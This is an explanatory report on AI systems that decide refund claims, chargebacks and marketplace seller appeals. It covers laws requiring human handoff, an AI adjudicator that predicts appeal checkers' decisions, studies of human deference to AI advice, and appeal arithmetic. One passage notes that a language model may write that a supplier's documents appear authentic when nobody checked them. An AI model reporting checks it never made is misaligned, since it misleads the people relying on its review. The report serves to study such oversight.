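A chargeback can also fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. Block told customers with unauthorised payments from linked bank accounts to file chargebacks with their banks, then challenged at least 75% of those chargebacks without checking whether the customer had authorised the payment. If a bank tried again, Block nearly always gave in, but some banks didn't try again because pursuing the case took time and money. Between 2019 and 2022, Block avoided paying on 25% to 36% of chargebacks.

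The networks have automated part of the process with fixed rules. Since 2018, Visa's system has assigned liability automatically in many disputes about fraud or missing authorisation, while the two sides exchange evidence in disputes about goods. Visa also offers a service that lets sellers set rules for refunding some disputed payments automatically before they become chargebacks. A seller might use it to refund every disputed payment under $20.

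Under Compelling Evidence 3.0, a Visa rule introduced in 2023, a seller can defeat a fraud claim by linking the disputed purchase to two earlier purchases on the same card that the customer didn't dispute as fraud. Details such as the device and delivery address must match. Such a match is better evidence than Block's "known device" alone, but a relative who used the family tablet without permission would also produce it. The rule settles whether the seller or the bank bears the loss, so a bank whose AI treated the match as proof against its own customer could still fail to investigate properly.

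### California's 15-minute rule

In July 2026, hackers took $125 from Amy Pollick's PayPal account, according to *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026). The company's chatbot couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" and the chatbot repeated the offer, four times in all.

Regulation E probably required PayPal to investigate the theft anyway, provided she had reported it properly. A firm may require customers to report to a particular number or address only if it has reasonable procedures for directing them there. A chatbot that repeats an offer it can't carry out is unlikely to count as a reasonable procedure.

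A California law signed in September requires large businesses to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours, on every channel the business uses for customer service. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual U.S. revenue and protects people whose account address is in California. These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer would be likely to think otherwise.

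The firm must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day, so it can comply by calling back the next day. Once the customer has reached someone, the firm must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Firms without a phone line don't need one if customers can reach a person promptly another way.

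The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and software suppliers such as Salesforce and Zendesk are already building the handoff into their products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If each customer left waiting counted as a separate violation, 1,000 of them could cost a firm almost $10 million. A firm has a defence if it used "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

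An early version of the bill had a five-minute limit and required a process for complaints from customers who couldn't get help, but legislators dropped both. A union, the Communications Workers of America, sponsored the bill, and the opponents included the California Bankers Association, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). An industry group objected that the bill treated free apps, business tools and online marketplaces alike. The final text excludes services that have a free option.

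That exclusion may matter for refund disputes on marketplaces. If a buyer claims under a marketplace's guarantee, the marketplace could argue that another firm sold the goods and that its service to the buyer was free. Sellers pay fees, but the law protects only natural persons and exempts channels reserved for business customers, so it gives an incorporated seller that loses a refund dispute no right to reach a human.

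### Similar laws elsewhere

Other American laws go beyond letting customers talk to a person, but mostly for decisions other than payment disputes. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request review by a trained person who can overturn an automated decision. Elliott points out that such laws apply to "consequential" matters such as credit, housing and employment, so they would not normally cover a refused refund. Georgia's law, which also takes effect in 2027, requires a person to approve an insurer's refusal of medical treatment. Federal officials announced in 2024 that the CFPB would start writing a rule to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed one.

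New York City has proposed rules that would presume a firm's practice deceptive and unconscionable if it offered no specified route to human help, though the firm could rebut the presumption. Firms would also have to count the automated interactions that ended without a transfer and those involving customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. These figures could expose loops like Pollick's. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on the proposal, notes that the required logs wouldn't show whether the person then corrected the charge.

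Spain's Law 10/2025 applies to large companies and to providers of essential services such as energy, telecoms and banking, and gave them twelve months to adapt. They can't rely on automated answering alone, and customers who phone can ask for a person. Companies must answer most complaints, such as one about a refused refund, within 15 working days. California's law sets no deadline for resolving a customer's problem.

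The EU has a narrower right that covers only financial services bought at a distance, so it wouldn't apply to the Irish buyer's kettle. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, lets customers obtain human intervention when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right mainly helps people understand a contract before they sign it. After that, it continues only "in justified cases", and the directive doesn't specify whether a refused payment dispute is one.

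### Reaching someone who can't change the decision

Suppose the customer with the missing $300 lives in California and her payment app is large enough for the state's law to apply. The app's AI refuses her claim after checking her account, and the firm sends a short explanation. She asks for a person and reaches one in 12 minutes. The employee can see the refusal but not the device records or the fraud score, and has no authority to pay. The firm has complied with California's law, because the law defines a customer service agent only as a natural person who provides customer service or support. If the investigation was reasonable, the firm may also have complied with Regulation E.

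The call could still help her. The employee might explain how to request the documents, which might show that the payment came from a phone she had reported stolen. But she would have to know that this mattered and persuade the firm to reopen a case it no longer had a duty to examine.

The Block order partly closed this gap by requiring both live staff and full investigations. A legislature could go further by requiring that the person who answers can see the evidence and either change the decision or pass the case to someone who can. That would turn access to a person into human review, though whether the review corrected mistakes would depend on how the firm ran it. Such review would cost more than a call centre whose staff can only read out the refusal, so firms are unlikely to offer it for a $300 claim unless the law requires it.

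## Seller appeals and what a second review corrects

An employee who can change a decision may still repeat the original mistake. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies this problem in marketplace sellers' appeals against penalties for breaking the marketplace's rules. Two of the three authors work at Amazon. A first reviewer, called the maker, screens each appeal. If the maker rejects it, a second reviewer, the checker, examines the case again and can overturn the rejection. These appeals concern penalties rather than refunds, but a seller can lose either kind of dispute because nobody looked at the right record.

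### Missing information behind apparent mistakes

Suppose a marketplace blocks a seller for offering counterfeits, and the seller submits an invoice. The maker finds the invoice unconvincing and rejects the appeal. The checker looks up the supplier in a business registry, finds that the supplier is genuine and reinstates the seller. The checker reached a different decision because it had more information, although the reversal can make it seem that the maker reasoned badly.

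Du and colleagues argue that many overturned decisions are like this. A language model that receives only the maker's file has the same limitation, and may obscure it by writing that the supplier's documents appear authentic when nobody has checked them.

Checkers overturned 19 of the 27 appeals in the paper's test set. The overturned cases involved 4.9 verification steps on average, compared with 2.0 for the others. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a checker who disagrees with a colleague may have to document more work. The paper doesn't measure what share of the mistakes came from missing information. Some disagreements are about judgement. For example, one reviewer accepts an ambiguous registry match as reasonable confirmation and another finds it insufficient. Makers also interpret their several overlapping sets of instructions differently.

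In one case, a customer received food that was three months out of date, and the marketplace penalised the seller. The goods had shipped from an Amazon warehouse, so it wasn't clear who was at fault. The seller supplied purchase orders and stock records, and later an independent inspection of the warehouse. A reviewer finally contacted the supplier directly. The records showed one defect and 4,523 sales without a problem, and the seller won after 107 days.

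### How the system reviews a rejection

Du and colleagues built an AI adjudicator that predicts the checker's decision. It stores past appeals as graphs. Each graph links a piece of evidence (an invoice) to a verification action (comparing it with a registry), then to a factor (the supplier is genuine) and then to a decision. If the checker disagreed with the maker, another link connects the maker's factor to the one that replaced it.

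The system runs on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and handles a new appeal as follows:

1. It turns the maker's rejection into a graph to identify the grounds for it.
2. It retrieves the 20 most similar past cases, and the model narrows them to five.
3. It looks for the same grounds in those cases and finds out what the checkers did about them.
4. It adapts those verification actions to the new case, for example by substituting the new supplier's name.
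5. It searches the file for evidence that supports each action, and marks the action as missing if there is none.
6. It approves the appeal, rejects it or asks for more information. A missing action that is critical leads to a request, such as for the original purchase invoice.

The system searches the file for evidence but doesn't check the registry, so it could accept a convincing forged invoice as genuine.

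The last column of the table is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Method | Agreement with the checker | Cases this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision in similar past cases | 37.0% | 10 of 27 |
| Model with past cases as plain text | 63.0% | 17 of 27 |
| The same, able to request information | 66.7% | 18 of 27 |
| Model alone | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
| Model alone, able to request information | 87.5% | 21 of 24 |
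| Full system | 95.8% | 23 of 24 |

Overturning every rejection would have matched the checker in 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%, and the model alone did no better than that. Du and colleagues conclude that adding past cases as plain text made the model worse. But their percentages are only possible if some methods were scored on 24 cases and others on 27, and the model got 17 right with or without the past cases.

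The largest gain came from letting the model request information. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counts a request as correct if the file lacked an essential check. The graph added only two more correct cases.

The live results are more informative. Of the first 136 appeals after 17 January 2026, the system matched the checker in 132, or 97.1% (the paper's abstract gives 96.3%). Rejecting every appeal would have matched the checker in 64% of cases. The system never approved a seller whom the checker kept blocked. The reported error rates imply that in three of the four disagreements, the system asked for information and the checker rejected the appeal. In the fourth, the system would have kept a seller blocked whom the checker reinstated.

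Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to internal tools that checkers had and the system lacked, including physical checks of warehouse bins. A request for information only helps if it goes to someone who can answer it, and a seller can't inspect Amazon's bins. The paper doesn't report whether checkers saw the system's output before deciding. If they did, some of their agreement with it may be deference.

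### How often people follow a wrong recommendation

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people were right and the AI disagreed, they switched to its wrong answer 20% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time, so keeping a wrong answer was the more common error. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had made their own decision first switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 48% when it was right.

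People may defer more to AI advice if it comes first. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

Volunteers in online experiments have little reason to work hard at tasks from other people's jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker deference to AI, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. But professional experience doesn't fully prevent deference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals followed the AI's advice 55% of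 the time, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the same research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Deciding first, reading reasons and taking longer

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But Berger and colleagues found that it also makes reviewers stubborn. To avoid both problems, they propose that a person and the AI decide separately and a second person decides when they disagree. In a simulation using the existing decisions, this procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

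This procedure may be a poor choice for appeals. It did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those gaps carried over to refunds, the procedure would be better only where the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI is probably right that often about refusals in general, but may not be about the ones people appeal.

Written reasons often make people defer to an AI even more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mostly when the AI was wrong, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no detectable effect. Ten experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the AI's verdict and confidence caused over-reliance,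 while showing them only search results and extracts from the evidence did not.

Reasons help when the reviewer can check them quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases that the debtor had not contested. Half of the reviews came with AI recommendations that linked to quotations and tables in the court file. Those reviews were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average legal requirement and about 26% faster. The students caught most of the wrong recommendations but still followed some. A refund reviewer could similarly check "the courier recorded a signature at 14:10" by opening the courier's record, but would not know which record to open for "the buyer's account is inconsistent".

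Extra time has mixed effects on how people use AI advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes one experiment in which extra time helped people move away from wrong advice they had seen at the start. In another, people decided before seeing the AI's advice, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. In both, extra time seems to have made people less attached to whichever answer came first. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that longer deliberation was associated with keeping one's own correct answer, but also with rejecting correct advice.

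### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the authority to pay the refund or reinstate the seller. Without it, human review is little more than symbolic, as the Amsterdam court found of the reviews at Uber. Reviewers also have to know that they may disagree with the AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases the AI got wrong.

The full file has to include the records that the first decision left out. A reviewer who only rereads the first decision-maker's file can correct a misreading but can't find out what the registry contains. For the same reason, both parties should be able to add evidence, as the food seller did, but an appeal shouldn't require it. eBay accepts appeals only with new information, which does little for a buyer if the first reviewer misread a clear photograph.

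Reviewers also need a way to say that the file has too little evidence to decide the case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. A reviewer who has just read a confidently worded refusal may therefore not think to ask for the courier's record. The review form could list "more information needed" beside the other two outcomes, with fields for which record is missing and who holds it.

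Reviewers who have too little time can miss serious defects. In the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment against debtors who had not responded, the court rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Law students working without AI rejected eight of 11 cases with defects that serious. They had up to ten minutes and a checklist, so time may not explain the whole difference. They also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect.

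Finally, reviewers must not be worse off for overturning a decision. In Du and colleagues' test cases, overturned rejections involved about 2.4 times as many verification steps as the rest. A firm that rewards reviewers for the number of cases they close therefore gives them a reason to agree with the first decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer can uphold a refusal with one click but must write a justification to overturn it, the firm should require a justification for both.

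### Appeals and the errors nobody contests

Even an excellent reviewer corrects only the cases that arrive. Suppose that an AI adjudicator refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. If 20% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, the firm corrects 120 errors and 880 remain. In general, appeals correct a share of the errors equal to

*a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *s* is their success rate. Here that is 12%.

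Real appeal rates can be lower still. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for private American health insurers to approve treatment in advance. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals and won at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals, which changed about 380,000 decisions. If only one in ten of the other refusals was wrong, about 363,000 errors remained, almost as many as the appeals had corrected. KFF cautions that some successful appeals may have supplied documents missing from the original request.

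Marketplace sellers often win appeals too. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the platforms' own figures on complaints about moderation decisions, such as removed listings, in the second half of 2025. Amazon fully or partly reversed 67.1% of 427,067 contested decisions, and Shein 93.5% of 514,510. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a rate of 30% for all online platforms over two years. The marketplaces' rates may be higher because they make worse decisions, or because their sellers appeal only when they are sure to win.

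A reversal rate is a poor measure of how many errors remain. In the example, 60% of appeals succeed because only wrongly refused people appeal. If 450 of the 9,000 people with invalid claims also appealed and lost, the success rate would fall to 18%. The firm might take the lower rate as proof that its refusals were sound, although the same 880 errors would remain.

Random checks reach people who never appeal. In the example, 800 of the 9,800 unappealed refusals are wrong. The table assumes that reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong refusals they see (90% in the second row) and never overturn a correct one.

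| What the firm does | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears appeals only | 200 | 120 | 880 |
| Hears appeals, with better reviewers | 200 | 180 | 820 |
| Makes appealing easier, so that half of those wrongly refused appeal | 500 | 300 | 700 |
| Hears appeals and checks 500 other refusals at random | 700 | about 144 | about 856 |
| Hears appeals and checks 2,450 others at random | 2,650 | 240 | 760 |
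| Reviews every refusal | 10,000 | 600 | 400 |

The firm would have to check 2,450 randomly chosen refusals to correct as many errors as it does by reviewing 200 appeals. Making appeals easier is therefore a much more efficient way to correct individual cases, and some platforms could make appealing much easier. German consumer groups found technical barriers and manipulative design in the complaint systems of ten platforms, including Amazon, Shein and Temu, according to MLex's *Major platforms' DSA reporting failures flagged by German consumer groups* (2026).

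Random checks are also less attractive if reviewers sometimes overturn correct refusals. About 459 of the 500 refusals in the smaller sample are correct. If reviewers overturned 5% of these, they would create 23 wrongful approvals while correcting about 24 wrongful refusals. On a marketplace, sellers would pay for the wrongful approvals.

Random checks are useful mainly because they reveal errors that appeals can't. A careful review of 500 unappealed refusals would find about 41 wrong ones, or 8.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The firm would then know that it probably owed money to several hundred more people. It might also find that many of the errors had the same cause. If 200 of the 800 hidden errors came from a rule that refused every claim after 30 days, regardless of the buyer's legal rights, about ten of those cases would appear in the sample. The firm could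 then search its records for every refusal based on that rule and pay all 200 people, which is more people than the appeals had helped.

A firm could choose which cases to check more cleverly, for instance by checking refusals that change when the software rewords the complaint. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Some checks should still be random, because the software may be consistently wrong about a case that looks easy. A marketplace should also sample the refunds it grants, because a seller who loses 60 euros to a false claim may find an appeal no more worthwhile than a wrongly refused buyer does.
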